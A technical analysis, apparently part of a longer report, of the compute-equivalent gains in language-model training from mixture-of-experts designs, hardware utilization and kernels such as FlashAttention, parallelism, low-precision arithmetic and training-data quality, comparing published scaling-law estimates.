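A smaller model needs less compute for each token but has fewer parameters in which to store what it learns. A mixture-of-experts model avoids this tradeoff by having many parameters and using only some of them for each token. Researchers broadly agree that this saves training compute, but their estimates of the saving range from about twofold to more than twentyfold, and they disagree about whether it grows or shrinks in larger runs.

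### How routing works

In a standard Transformer layer, attention combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward block then processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts layer has many feed-forward blocks, called experts, where the standard layer has one. Each token goes through four steps:

1. A small network called the router scores every expert for this token.
2. The layer picks the experts with the highest scores, usually between one and a dozen.
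3. Only these experts process the token.
4. The layer adds their outputs together, usually weighted by the router's scores.

The router learns its scores during training. Because it may send most tokens to a few experts, developers usually add a penalty for uneven use. Some designs also have a shared expert that processes every token.

*Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues, 2024) gives a count that shows how a model can have many more parameters with little extra compute. In a layer of width $d$, attention has about $4d^2$ parameters and the feed-forward block $8d^2$, for a total of $12d^2$. With 64 full-size experts, the layer has $4d^2 + 64 \times 8d^2 = 516d^2$ parameters, 43 times as many. If each token uses one expert, it still passes through only $12d^2$ parameters, plus the router. In the rule $C \approx 6ND$, $N$ must therefore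 be the number of active parameters, the ones a single token uses.

### The early evidence for a shrinking gain

Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, trained 168 models at DeepMind, with 2 to 512 experts and three kinds of router. Routing lowered the loss at every size they tried. They described the results with the formula

$$\log L = a\log N + b\log E + c\log N\log E + d$$

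where $N$ is the number of active parameters and $E$ is the number of experts, adjusted because very large numbers of experts help less. The coefficient $b$ is negative, so more experts lower the loss. But $c$ was positive for all three routers, which means that experts help less as the model grows.

For the best router, the formula implies that a model with 128 experts and 5 million active parameters performs as well as a dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) with about 10 times as many parameters. At 1.3 billion active parameters, the ratio falls to 3.6. Every model trained on 130 billion tokens, so these are also ratios of training compute. The formula predicts that the advantage disappears at 937 billion active parameters for the best router and at about 85 billion for the other two, all far beyond the sizes tested. Clark and colleagues warned that these limits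 depend heavily on the amount of training text and would probably rise with more of it.

### Two estimates of a growing gain

Krajewski and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They trained over 100 models with 64 times the usual feed-forward parameters and varied the granularity $G$, the number of smaller experts into which they split each full-size one. A token goes to $G$ of these smaller experts, so its compute hardly changes. They fitted one formula to the mixture-of-experts models and another to dense ones:

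$$L_{\text{MoE}} = 0.47 + \left(18.1 + \frac{2.1}{G^{0.58}}\right)\frac{1}{N^{0.115}} + \frac{30.8}{D^{0.147}}$$

$$L_{\text{dense}} = 0.47 + \frac{16.3}{N^{0.126}} + \frac{26.7}{D^{0.127}}$$

Here $N$ is the total number of parameters. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) restates the first formula with active parameters, but only the total gives losses close to those in the original paper. Krajewski and colleagues then found the best model size, amount of text and granularity for each budget. A mixture-of-experts model trained with $10^{20}$ FLOPs matched a dense model trained with 20 times as much compute, and beyond $10^{25}$ FLOPs the factor exceeded 40.

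Both figures are extrapolations. The largest of these models had 3.7 billion parameters, about 86 million of them active, and trained on at most 130 billion tokens, so its training took less than $7 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs. The figure of 40 is also very sensitive to the fit. Comparing the rounded coefficients above with the paper's predicted losses gives gains of about 18 at $10^{20}$ FLOPs and 26 at $10^{25}$, and rounding alone can explain the difference from 40. The fitted loss floor of 0.47 is another reason for caution, since fits to web text usually give a floor of 1.7 to 2.0.

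Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, found a smaller gain that grows faster. They work at Ant Group, which develops the Ling models, and trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. Most of their comparisons used between $10^{18}$ and $3 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs. They summarized the gain in a formula that depends on the budget, the size of the experts and the activation ratio (the share of experts that each token uses). For an activation ratio of 3.1 percent and a near-optimal expert size, it gives:

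| Budget in FLOPs | Gain over a dense model |
|---|---|
| $10^{18}$ | 2.9 |
| $10^{20}$ | 4.6 |
| $10^{22}$ | 7.2 |
| $10^{25}$ | 15 |

The gain grows by about 26 percent with every tenfold increase in compute, compared with about 15 percent for Krajewski and colleagues. Both rates are far below the 90 percent for the move from LSTMs to Transformers.

The "over 7" at $10^{22}$ FLOPs is therefore a prediction, but Tian and colleagues tested it on one pair of larger models. They compared Ling-mini-beta, which has 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active, with a dense model of 6.1 billion parameters. Both trained on a trillion tokens, so the dense model used 7.2 times as much compute. The final losses differed by about 0.01, and Ling-mini-beta averaged 45.5 on a set of standard tests against 44.0 for the dense model. A constant gain of 4.6 would not have been enough to produce this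 result. However, a single pair is weak evidence for a growth rate, and a trillion tokens is at least three times the best amount for either model by their own rules.

### Why the studies disagree

A fair comparison of dense and mixture-of-experts models uses the best split of compute between model size and training text for each. Tian and colleagues fitted separate rules for this split. With $10^{22}$ FLOPs, the best dense model trains on about 180 billion tokens, while the best mixture-of-experts model does 44 percent less arithmetic per token and trains on about 320 billion. Training both on 180 billion tokens would give the mixture-of-experts model too little text.

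Krajewski and colleagues and Tian and colleagues both attribute the earlier result from Clark and colleagues to the fixed length of the training runs. With 128 experts and 130 billion tokens, each expert in that study was trained on about a billion tokens on average, whatever its size, so larger experts had less text relative to their size. The training curves of Ling-mini-beta are consistent with this explanation. It learned more slowly than the dense model at first and caught up later, so a short run would have made its design look worse.

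However, training length doesn't seem to explain everything. With 130 billion tokens for every model and 64 full-size experts, the formulas from Krajewski and colleagues still give a gain that grows from about 5 at 5 million active parameters to nearly 7 at 86 million. For the same sizes, text and number of experts, the formula from Clark and colleagues gives a gain that falls from 7.5 to 4.7. The two groups used different routers, and Clark and colleagues put experts in only every other layer. Either difference might matter, but nobody has isolated their effects.

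The size of the experts affects both the gain and how it changes with compute. By the formula from Krajewski and colleagues, switching from a granularity of 16 to full-size experts would roughly double the compute needed at $2 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs. But more experts need a larger router. With 64 times the usual feed-forward parameters and a granularity of 16, the router has a third as many parameters as the rest of the active network at a width of 256, but only 2 percent as many at a width of 4,096. Finely divided experts therefore add proportionally less overhead in large models, which helps their gain grow with scale.

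Krajewski and colleagues found that smaller experts generally gave a lower loss, but Tian and colleagues found that the loss rose again once experts became too small. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the main experiments by Krajewski and colleagues went down only to experts one-sixteenth the size of a standard feed-forward block, while the best size in the study by Tian and colleagues was about one twenty-fourth.

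The gain also grows faster with compute when a smaller share of the experts is active. In Tian and colleagues' formula, the gain rises by 26 percent per tenfold increase in compute when 3.1 percent of the experts are active, but by only 11 percent when a quarter are. The smallest share, 0.8 percent, gave the lowest loss at every budget they tested. They report that this agrees with *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025). *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) also finds that activating a smaller share lowers the achievable loss at every budget, with more total parameters and fewer active ones.

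None of this accounts for the gap between 20 and 4.6 at $10^{20}$ FLOPs. Krajewski and colleagues activated a smaller share of the experts, but at that share the formula from Tian and colleagues still gives only about 5.5. Tian and colleagues cite tuning as another cause. In large runs, mixture-of-experts models need larger batches and slightly lower learning rates than dense models, and the best values change with the compute budget. Tian and colleagues tuned these settings for each budget and report that Krajewski and colleagues used uniform ones. That makes the lower estimate more credible, although it too needs confirmation from larger runs.

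### Equal parameters, memory and communication

In all these comparisons, the mixture-of-experts model can have many more parameters than the dense one. *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (Li, Xuyang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two with the same total number of parameters and the same training compute. The dense model has the advantage of using all its parameters for every token, but a mixture-of-experts model with a fifth of its parameters active can process about five times as many tokens for the same compute.

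Li and colleagues trained nearly 200 models with about 2 billion parameters and over 50 with about 7 billion. The mixture-of-experts models outperformed the dense ones when they used a suitable share of their parameters for each token. The best share was about 20 percent at both sizes. To remove the advantage of extra text, the researchers trained on the same text more than once, and the mixture-of-experts models could still outperform the dense ones.

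The best share of 20 percent is consistent with the 0.8 percent from Tian and colleagues because the two studies hold different things fixed. Tian and colleagues kept the compute per token constant and added experts, so a smaller active share meant a larger model. When the total number of parameters is fixed instead, a smaller share leaves fewer parameters to process each token, and at some point this loss outweighs the benefit of the extra tokens.

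Total parameters matter because they take up memory. Ling-mini-beta needs about a seventh of the dense model's arithmetic per token but has almost three times as many parameters. At two bytes per parameter, that is 35 gigabytes compared with 12. When the model is in use, the chips also have to keep reading expert parameters from their main memory, which can limit speed more than the arithmetic does. In *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025) nevertheless conclude that mixture-of-experts models can be more memory-efficient than dense ones, based on over 280 runs with models of up to 5 billion total parameters.

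Large models spread their experts over many chips, so tokens have to be sent to the right expert and back. FLOP counts leave out this communication. Krajewski and colleagues ran one timed test with about 7 million active parameters. A granularity of 8 worked best, and at 16 the routing overhead outweighed the benefit. They still measured a large time saving over full-size experts.

### What a larger gain does to the historical total

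Gundlach and colleagues describe their constant gain of 2 as an upper bound. Of the earlier papers they base it on, one put the gain slightly under 2, another put it well below 2, and a third reported larger gains but did not compare models at equal compute. They also cite Li and colleagues, who studied a different question by comparing models with equal total parameters.

Their total gain of 3,360 for 2012–2023 consists of a factor of 1,309 that grows with compute, the factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, and about 1.28 for everything else. Because the gains multiply, their shares have to be calculated from logarithms. The growing part accounts for $\ln 1{,}309 / \ln 3{,}360$, or 88 percent. Replacing the 2, and leaving the other factors alone, gives:

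| Mixture-of-experts gain | Total gain | Growing share if this gain is constant | Growing share if this gain grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,360 | 88% | 97% |
| 7 | 11,800 | 77% | 97% |
| 20 | 33,600 | 69% | 98% |

The size of the gain strongly affects the total. With a gain of 7, the total is within a factor of two of the 22,000-fold estimate, and with a gain of 20 it exceeds that estimate. The split between scale-dependent and scale-invariant progress depends much more on whether the gain grows with scale. If it does, nearly all of the reconstructed progress depends on scale, whether the gain is 7 or 20.

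The last column overstates growth, however, because it counts all of a gain that increases with scale, including the part already present at small scale. The formula from Tian and colleagues gives a gain of 1.8 when extrapolated to $10^{16}$ FLOPs, well below the data. That is close to the constant that Gundlach and colleagues use. At $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs the formula gives 7.4, so growth contributes a factor of about 4.

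The factors of 7 and 20 also probably don't belong in a history that ends in 2023. Both rely on finely divided experts, which came into use around 2024, and Gundlach and colleagues leave out later improvements for this reason. For the older designs, the formula from Clark and colleagues gives a gain of about 2.2 at $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs with 128 experts. A factor of 2 is therefore reasonable for the period, even if the gain was not constant.

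The newer estimates matter more for progress since then. If compute rises 4.1-fold a year, the formula from Tian and colleagues implies that the gain over a dense Transformer grows by about 15 percent a year even if the design doesn't change, instead of staying twofold.

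## Kernels, parallelism and hardware utilization

Developers can also save time by getting more operations per second from the same chips, for example by using faster kernels (the small programs that carry out individual operations on a chip), dividing a training run among chips more efficiently, or doing arithmetic on numbers with fewer bits. The number of operations needed to reach a given loss stays the same, so the compute-equivalent gain is 1 however much time they save.

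### Measuring utilization

Engineers calculate utilization from the speed at which a run processes text:

$$u = \frac{\text{tokens per second} \times \text{FLOPs per token}}{\text{number of chips} \times \text{peak FLOPs per second per chip}}$$

Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a utilization of 38 to 43 percent. An H100 peaks at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the cluster peaks at $1.62 \times 10^{19}$ operations a second. At six operations per parameter, training on one token takes $2.43 \times 10^{12}$ operations. Raising utilization from 40 to 60 percent would therefore increase the cluster's speed from about 2.7 million to 4 million tokens a second and shorten a run of $10^{25}$ FLOPs from 18 days to 12.

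The factor of 1.5 applies at every level of loss. If $n$ chips with peak rate $P$ run for a time $T$, they perform $C = nPuT$ operations, and the scaling curve becomes

$$L = L_\infty + k(nPuT)^{-\alpha}$$

Raising utilization $u$ from 0.4 to 0.6 multiplies compute by 1.5 regardless of the other values. With the exponent of 0.093 used earlier, a developer who keeps the same chips and training time lowers the reducible loss by about 4 percent. The basic argument for scale invariance is that better utilization multiplies compute without changing the learning curve, which is the form used in growth models.

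This multiplier is easy to count twice. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 post whose author claims no expertise in training language models, describes a company whose utilization falls from 60 to 40 percent when it buys more chips and then recovers through better engineering. If the company doubled its chips, it would perform twice as many operations as before once utilization was back at 60 percent, but someone who counted a factor of 2 for the chips and another 1.5 for the engineering would get 3. Training compute, as defined here, counts the operations a run actually performs, so it already includes any change in utilization.

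Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has estimated that efficiency improves about fourfold a year. The post suggests that this estimate may involve the same kind of double counting, because his description of the improvements includes running a model more efficiently on its hardware.

Published utilization figures also depend on which operations engineers count. Many training runs discard intermediate results to save memory and recompute them later. The usual measure, model FLOPs utilization, excludes this recomputation. *MLSYSIM* (2026) reports that utilization for Google's PaLM was 46.2 percent without recomputation and 57.8 percent with it included.

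### FlashAttention and memory traffic

A chip can perform arithmetic only as fast as its memory supplies the numbers. *FiDO* (2022) gives the standard formula:

$$\text{speed} = \min(\text{peak speed},\ \text{operations per byte} \times \text{bytes per second})$$

Nvidia's A100 performs up to 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, while its main memory supplies 1.5 to 2 trillion bytes per second. To reach its peak speed, the chip has to perform roughly 150 to 200 operations for every byte it fetches. It also has about 20 megabytes of much faster memory next to its arithmetic units, which is too little to hold the intermediate results of a large attention calculation.

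Standard attention moves a lot of data to and from main memory. It writes a score for every pair of tokens, reads the scores back to turn them into weights, writes the weights, and reads those back to combine the tokens' information. With 64 sequences of 1,024 tokens and 16 attention heads, one layer produces over a billion scores.

Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *FlashAttention*, avoided most of this traffic by processing the scores in blocks small enough for the fast memory. The difficulty is that each weight depends on all the scores in its row, because the weights have to add up to 1. FlashAttention therefore keeps two running numbers for each row, the largest score so far, $m$, and a sum of exponentials, $\ell$. When a new block of scores $s_j$ arrives, it updates the sum:

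$$\ell_{\text{new}} = e^{m_{\text{old}}-m_{\text{new}}}\,\ell_{\text{old}} + \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{block}} e^{s_j-m_{\text{new}}}$$

FlashAttention rescales the partial output in the same way, so the final result matches that of standard attention apart from rounding. Instead of storing the scores, it recalculates them when computing the gradients.

Dao and colleagues measured both versions on an A100 with a medium-sized GPT-2:

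| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Operations (billions) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| Main-memory traffic (gigabytes) | 40.3 | 4.4 |
| Time (milliseconds) | 41.7 | 7.3 |

FlashAttention did 13 percent more arithmetic than standard attention but finished almost six times as fast. Standard attention moved 40.3 gigabytes to and from the A100's memory, and that transfer alone takes at least 20 milliseconds at the A100's memory speed.

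FlashAttention sped up training without changing the learning curve. The small GPT-2 model reached the same perplexity (the exponential of the loss), 18.2, with FlashAttention and with two other implementations. Training took 2.7 days with FlashAttention, 4.7 days with Nvidia's Megatron-LM and 9.5 days with Hugging Face's implementation. FlashAttention was thus 1.7 times as fast as Megatron-LM and 3.5 times as fast as Hugging Face's less optimized code.

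FlashAttention can also improve the model indirectly by making longer contexts practical, since a model with a longer context can have a lower loss. With a context four times as long, the small GPT-2 still trained 1.3 times as fast as the Megatron-LM version and reached a perplexity of 17.5, a loss about 0.04 lower. Faster code can thus lead a developer to choose a different model, with a different learning curve. The plain multiplier covers only the benefit of training the same model faster.

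### Speed-ups in small and large models

Sanderson and colleagues classify FlashAttention as compute-independent, but in their experiments its speed-up grew with model size. Training time fell from 106 to 83 minutes (a speed-up of 1.28×) for the model with about 50 million parameters and from 484 to 320 minutes (1.51×) for the one with about 110 million.

A fixed overhead could produce this rise. If each run included 44 minutes of work that FlashAttention didn't affect, and the rest became 1.6 times as fast, the run times would match these four exactly. The speed-up would then approach a limit of 1.6 in larger runs. However, the rest of the work would have to take seven times as long in the larger model, which has only 2.2 times the parameters, so other settings probably differed too. A longer context in the larger model could have raised the speed-up by itself.

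Dao (2023), in *FlashAttention-2*, varied context length and model size separately. He measured training speed on eight A100s, in trillions of operations per second per chip:

| Model and context | Without FlashAttention | With FlashAttention-2 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters, 2,000 tokens | 142 | 196 | 1.4 |
| 2.7 billion parameters, 2,000 tokens | 149 | 205 | 1.4 |
| 1.3 billion parameters, 8,000 tokens | 72 | 220 | 3.1 |
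| 2.7 billion parameters, 8,000 tokens | 80 | 225 | 2.8 |

Doubling the model size barely changed the speed-up, while quadrupling the context length roughly doubled it. In the earlier GPT-2 experiments, the speed-up over Megatron-LM was also similar across model sizes, at about 1.7 times for both the small and the medium model.

At a fixed context length, the speed-up from a faster attention kernel should eventually shrink as models grow. In a Transformer of width $d$ with a context of $T$ tokens, comparing tokens takes about $T/6d$ times as much arithmetic as everything else. For a context of 8,192 tokens, that ratio is two-thirds at a width of 2,048 and one-twelfth at a width of 16,384. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model in which these comparisons took only about 2 percent of the arithmetic, partly because tokens were compared only within the same document. So the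 benefit of a faster kernel grows with training compute only if developers lengthen the context enough to make up for wider models.

Very small models use hardware inefficiently because every operation takes some time to start and small matrices leave many of a chip's arithmetic units idle. *Neurograf v1* (2026), a report on a family of Romanian language models trained on four H100s, gives a utilization of 12.4 percent for the smallest model, which has 160 million parameters. Utilization was highest for the mid-sized models and lower at 6 billion parameters. Removing start-up delays may speed up a small model a lot and a large one hardly at all, so a time saving measured on a small model can overstate the saving in a large run.

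### Dividing a run among chips

The training of Chinchilla, which would take a single chip almost nineteen years, would take a thousand such chips about a week if they worked together perfectly. Engineers combine three main ways of dividing the work:

- In data parallelism, several copies of the model process different parts of the training text, then average their gradients so that they all make the same adjustment.
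- In tensor parallelism, several chips share the matrix multiplications within each layer and exchange partial results.
- In pipeline parallelism, each group of chips holds a few consecutive layers and passes its output to the next group.

Just storing a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes 2,000 gigabytes, and an A100 has at most 80 gigabytes of memory. The simplest form of data parallelism doesn't help on its own, because each chip needs a whole copy of the model. In *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021) combined data, tensor and pipeline parallelism to run a model of this size on 3,072 chips at 52 percent of peak speed.

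The value of parallelism methods depends strongly on scale, so no single multiplier describes it. A small model that fits on one chip doesn't need tensor or pipeline parallelism, while a trillion-parameter model is impractical without some way of splitting it up. Parallelism lets developers move further along the same learning curve without making it steeper, and the result appears in historical accounts as growth in training compute.

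Dividing the work also has costs. Suppose a pipeline has $p$ stages and each batch of text is cut into $m$ pieces. The last piece leaves the pipeline after $m+p-1$ time slots, but each stage works for only $m$ of them. Without a cleverer schedule, each stage is idle for a fraction

$$\frac{p-1}{m+p-1}$$

of the time. With 8 stages and 32 pieces, that is 18 percent. If the developer doubles the number of chips by running two such pipelines and keeps the total batch the same, each pipeline gets 16 pieces and is idle 30 percent of the time. Larger batches reduce the waste, but beyond some size, additional text in each batch improves the model less.

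In practice the losses have been smaller. Llama 3's utilization fell from 43 percent on about 8,000 chips to 41 percent on about 16,000, because each copy of the model had less text to process in each step. In *MegaScale* (2024), utilization for a 175-billion-parameter model fell from 59.1 to 55.2 percent as the cluster grew to 12,288 chips and the batch size stayed constant. For a 352-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model in *MegaScale-MoE* (2025), it fell from 32.5 to 27.9 percent.

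Better communication software can therefore give a larger speedup on a larger cluster. On 12,288 chips, MegaScale's utilization was 14 percentage points above Megatron-LM's, which makes it about 1.34 times as fast. When the batch grew along with the cluster, Megatron-LM's utilization fell by only 1.6 points and MegaScale's by almost nothing, so the advantage grew slowly. *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* (2024) reports that communication limits become more severe with larger clusters and newer chips. Better software could then save more time in future runs, but at most the time lost to communication.

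### Lower-precision arithmetic

Most of the figures above assume numbers stored in 16 bits. Newer chips can also calculate with 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, which take less memory and allow a higher peak speed. Coarser rounding introduces errors, so engineers usually keep the most sensitive calculations at higher precision.

Lower precision complicates comparisons of utilization. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports 368 trillion operations per second per H100 when training DeepSeek-V3 with 8-bit numbers. That is 37 percent of the chip's 16-bit peak but about 19 percent of its 8-bit peak, which is twice as high. Some reports calculate utilization against the 16-bit peak whatever precision they use, so a 4-bit run can exceed 100 percent, as *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) notes.

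Unlike FlashAttention, very low precision can noticeably change the loss. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) compares 4-bit and 8-bit training of a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens. The 4-bit loss was less than 1 percent higher for most of the run and slightly over 1.5 percent higher near the end. Switching to 16-bit precision for the last phase reduced this gap. Scores on other tests hardly changed between 4-bit and 8-bit training.

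A 1.5 percent gap in loss can cancel much of the speed-up from 4-bit training, and more of it at larger scales. On the Transformer curve from Gundlach and colleagues, a run of $10^{16}$ FLOPs with a loss 1.5 percent too high would need about 1.3 times the compute to close the gap. At $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs it would need about 1.7 times, because less reducible loss remains and each further reduction takes more compute. If 4-bit arithmetic doubled training speed at both scales, the net gain would fall from about 1.5 times to 1.15 times. These figures assume that the percentage gap stays the same at every scale, which nobody has established.

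The method may also need to change with scale. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) tests 4-bit methods on an 8-billion-parameter dense model and a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, trained on up to a trillion tokens. At this scale, some layers had to stay at higher precision to keep the loss close to that of 16-bit training. Many other promising methods have been tried only on small models and short runs, so their savings in large runs are uncertain.

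### Recent runs and the ceiling

Published utilization figures show no rise over the years, though they should have risen if better engineering had steadily increased efficiency. The Beam report gives 21 percent during steady training on Nvidia's B300 chips, or 18 percent including the slow periods after restarts. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports an average of about 21 percent for the main part of its training, with a peak of 31 percent, and only 8 percent in a later phase that handled text in a less regular way.

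| Run | Hardware | Utilization |
|---|---|---|
| Trillion-parameter test, Narayanan and colleagues | 3,072 GPUs | 52% |
| PaLM | 6,144 TPU v4 chips | 46% |
| 175-billion-parameter test, *MegaScale* | 12,288 GPUs | 55% |
| Llama 3 | about 16,000 H100s | 41% |
| EngGPT2 | up to 512 GPUs | 21% |
| Beam | B300s | 18% |

The models, developers and counting methods differ, so this isn't a controlled trend. Beam uses only some of its parameters for each token, which makes high utilization harder to achieve. Some published figures are also wrong. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) found an error in Megatron-LM that overstated the operation count of one mixture-of-experts design about threefold.

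Faster chips also make high utilization harder. FlashAttention-2 reached 73 percent of the A100's peak, but the same code reached only about a third of the H100's. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, doubled the speed of matrix multiplication without speeding up exponentials as much, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Exponentials then limited the speed of attention, so FlashAttention-4 had to approximate them with simpler arithmetic. Rewriting code for a new chip may therefore save a great deal of time compared with running the old code, even while utilization stays the same from year to year.

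For a given chip and precision, utilization can't exceed 100 percent, so raising it can make a run at 40 percent at most 2.5 times as fast. Dao reports that even well-optimized matrix multiplication reaches only 80 to 90 percent of peak, so a practical limit is closer to 2.1 times. For a run at 20 percent, the theoretical limit is 5 times and the practical one about 4.

The 100 percent ceiling on utilization also limits how much the gains from better engineering can depend on scale. If a small run has 50 percent utilization and a large one 25 percent, perfect engineering would make the first 2 times as fast and the second 4 times as fast. The gain from Transformers over LSTMs, by contrast, keeps growing with compute for as long as the fitted curves hold. New chips and shorter number formats can raise peak speed, but a forecaster who measures compute by peak speed has already counted that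 improvement. Shorter formats also have a limit, since a number needs at least one bit.

### Systems code written by AI

AI systems can already improve some of this code. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, cite AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent based on language models, which found improvements that cut training time by 1 percent. Halving training time would take 69 such cuts, each reducing the remaining time by 1 percent. If utilization started at 40 percent, halving training time would use up most of the practical room for improvement on the same hardware.

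Speeding up a single kernel helps only with the part of training that uses it. If the kernel takes a share $q$ of training time and becomes $s$ times as fast, the whole run becomes

$$\frac{1}{1-q+q/s}$$

times as fast. For a kernel that takes a fifth of the time, the limit is 1.25, even if the kernel becomes infinitely fast.

Engineers have been optimizing attention kernels for years. In *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026) report that their kernel was on average 7.3 percent faster than FlashAttention-4, but 1.5 percent slower in one of the calculations that language models use. If attention took a fifth of training time, a 7.3 percent faster kernel would shorten the run by about 1.4 percent.

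*AVO* (2026) describes an evolutionary search in which AI agents propose changes to a program, and discusses attention kernels on the same generation of chips. Such agents could greatly reduce the work of adapting code to each new chip, and could find improvements sooner than human engineers would. But for a fixed chip and number format, the same limit on utilization applies.

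## Data quality, distillation and reinforcement learning

Researchers can compare two networks or two optimizers by training both on the same text and looking at the losses, but they can't compare two training texts this way. The irreducible loss depends on the text, so a model trained and tested on repetitive product listings will have a lower loss than one trained and tested on novels, without being any better. Testing both models on a third text makes their losses comparable, but favours the model whose training text is more similar to it.

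Studies of training data usually compare scores on tasks such as multiple-choice questions, so they measure compute-equivalent gains at a fixed score rather than a fixed loss. The measured gain depends on the choice of tasks, and developers can choose training text to suit the tests. Distillation and reinforcement learning raise the same problem, and they also use compute that is easy to omit from the total.

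### How much recent progress came from data

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is progress in data. His main example is the Chinese model Qwen3, which has nearly the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs much better. He attributes the improvement almost entirely to a larger training set that more closely matches the skills developers test. Millidge acknowledges that he offers no detailed evidence, and suggests testing this by training old and new designs on both old and new data, with the same compute for each.

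In *Pretraining Progress Is Mostly Coming from Data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose one public training recipe and one public text dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on combinations of the two with up to $10^{19}$ FLOPs. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the datasets from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. On a set of ten fairly easy tests, the newest dataset gave a gain of 12.0 over the oldest, while the newest recipe gave a gain of 3.7 over the oldest.

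Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent, because adding a data effect to a recipe effect explains 88 percent of the variance in scores. But independent gains of 12.0 from data and 3.7 from the recipe would multiply to 44 over the six years, and Patel and Han's estimate for changing both together compounds to only about 15. The split between data and recipe therefore depends on which changes first. If the recipe changes first, it contributes a factor of 3.7 and the data about 4. If the data change first, they contribute 12 and the recipe only about 1.25.

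The result also depends on the tests. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes code, patents and legal opinions, did much worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText, probably because the tests hardly covered that kind of material.

Patel and Han did not establish how the data gain changes in larger runs. They suspect that it shrinks, because a large model has enough capacity to absorb poor text along with good. Even if the gain from choosing text carefully shrinks, the gain from having more of it should grow with compute, because OpenWebText, the 2019 dataset, has only about 9 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of $10^{19}$ FLOPs needs about 6 billion, so OpenWebText was just large enough for their biggest runs. A run at the 2023 level of $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs would need about 210 billion tokens, or 23 passes through OpenWebText, and repeated text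 becomes less useful after about four passes.

### The DataComp-LM comparison

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, set up a test in which every participant trains the same model with the same settings and changes only the training text. The raw material is 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They built their own 3.8-trillion-token dataset, DCLM-Baseline, by removing spam and duplicates, then keeping the 10 percent of remaining documents that a small classifier rated highest.

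Gundlach and colleagues cite a claimed tenfold gain for the DCLM-Baseline dataset, but the main comparisons in the DCLM paper show somewhat smaller gains. A model trained mostly on DCLM-Baseline performed about as well as Llama 3 8B with 6.6 times less compute, and another scored higher than Llama 2 7B on the MMLU exam questions with 7 times less.

Part of this saving comes from the difference in training length. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, far more than is compute-optimal for a model of its size. Under the second Chinchilla fit used earlier, such a run takes about 5.5 times the compute that a compute-optimal run would need to reach the same loss, while the DCLM run takes about 2.1 times. This difference could account for a factor of 2.6 in the 6.6-fold saving, leaving a factor of about 2.5 for the data and everything else.

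The paper's comparisons at equal size and training length are more informative. These are scores for models with 7 billion parameters and about 140 billion training tokens, on a set of 22 tasks:

| Training text | Score |
|---|---|
| C4 | 34.2 |
| Dolma | 35.0 |
| RedPajama | 35.3 |
| RefinedWeb | 36.9 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 38.7 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 44.1 |

Doubling the training text raised the score by 3.2 points with FineWeb-Edu and 4.8 with DCLM-Baseline. At those rates, the 2.7-point gap between C4 and RefinedWeb equals less than one doubling of compute. This agrees with Gundlach and colleagues' conclusion that most historical web datasets in the study are within a factor of 3 of one another. DCLM-Baseline's lead over C4 equals two to three doublings, or roughly a four- to ninefold gain. A tenfold gain is therefore plausible over the weakest older datasets, but too high an estimate for the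 better ones.

Li, Fang and colleagues also checked whether small experiments can be used to choose the best data for larger ones. Across ten methods, scores at 400 million parameters correlated at 0.84 with scores at 7 billion, and scores at 2.8 billion correlated at 0.98. Data that works well at one size therefore usually works well at the next, but the gain may not stay constant, because the best dataset's lead could shrink a great deal without changing the ranking.

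### Filtering when good text runs out

In DataComp-LM's standard comparisons, the pool of raw text is always about 57 times as large as the amount used in training, so a strict filter leaves enough text at every scale they cover. It doesn't leave enough for the largest models. At 20 tokens per parameter, a trillion-parameter model needs 20 trillion tokens, five times as many as DCLM-Baseline contains.

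Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, studied the effect of filtering when the data pool stays fixed and compute grows. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions of it. RefinedWeb's filters kept 13 percent of the sample, and the full DCLM process kept 2.1 percent, or about 14 million tokens. They then trained increasingly large models for increasingly long runs, repeating the text as needed, and measured loss on three other text collections.

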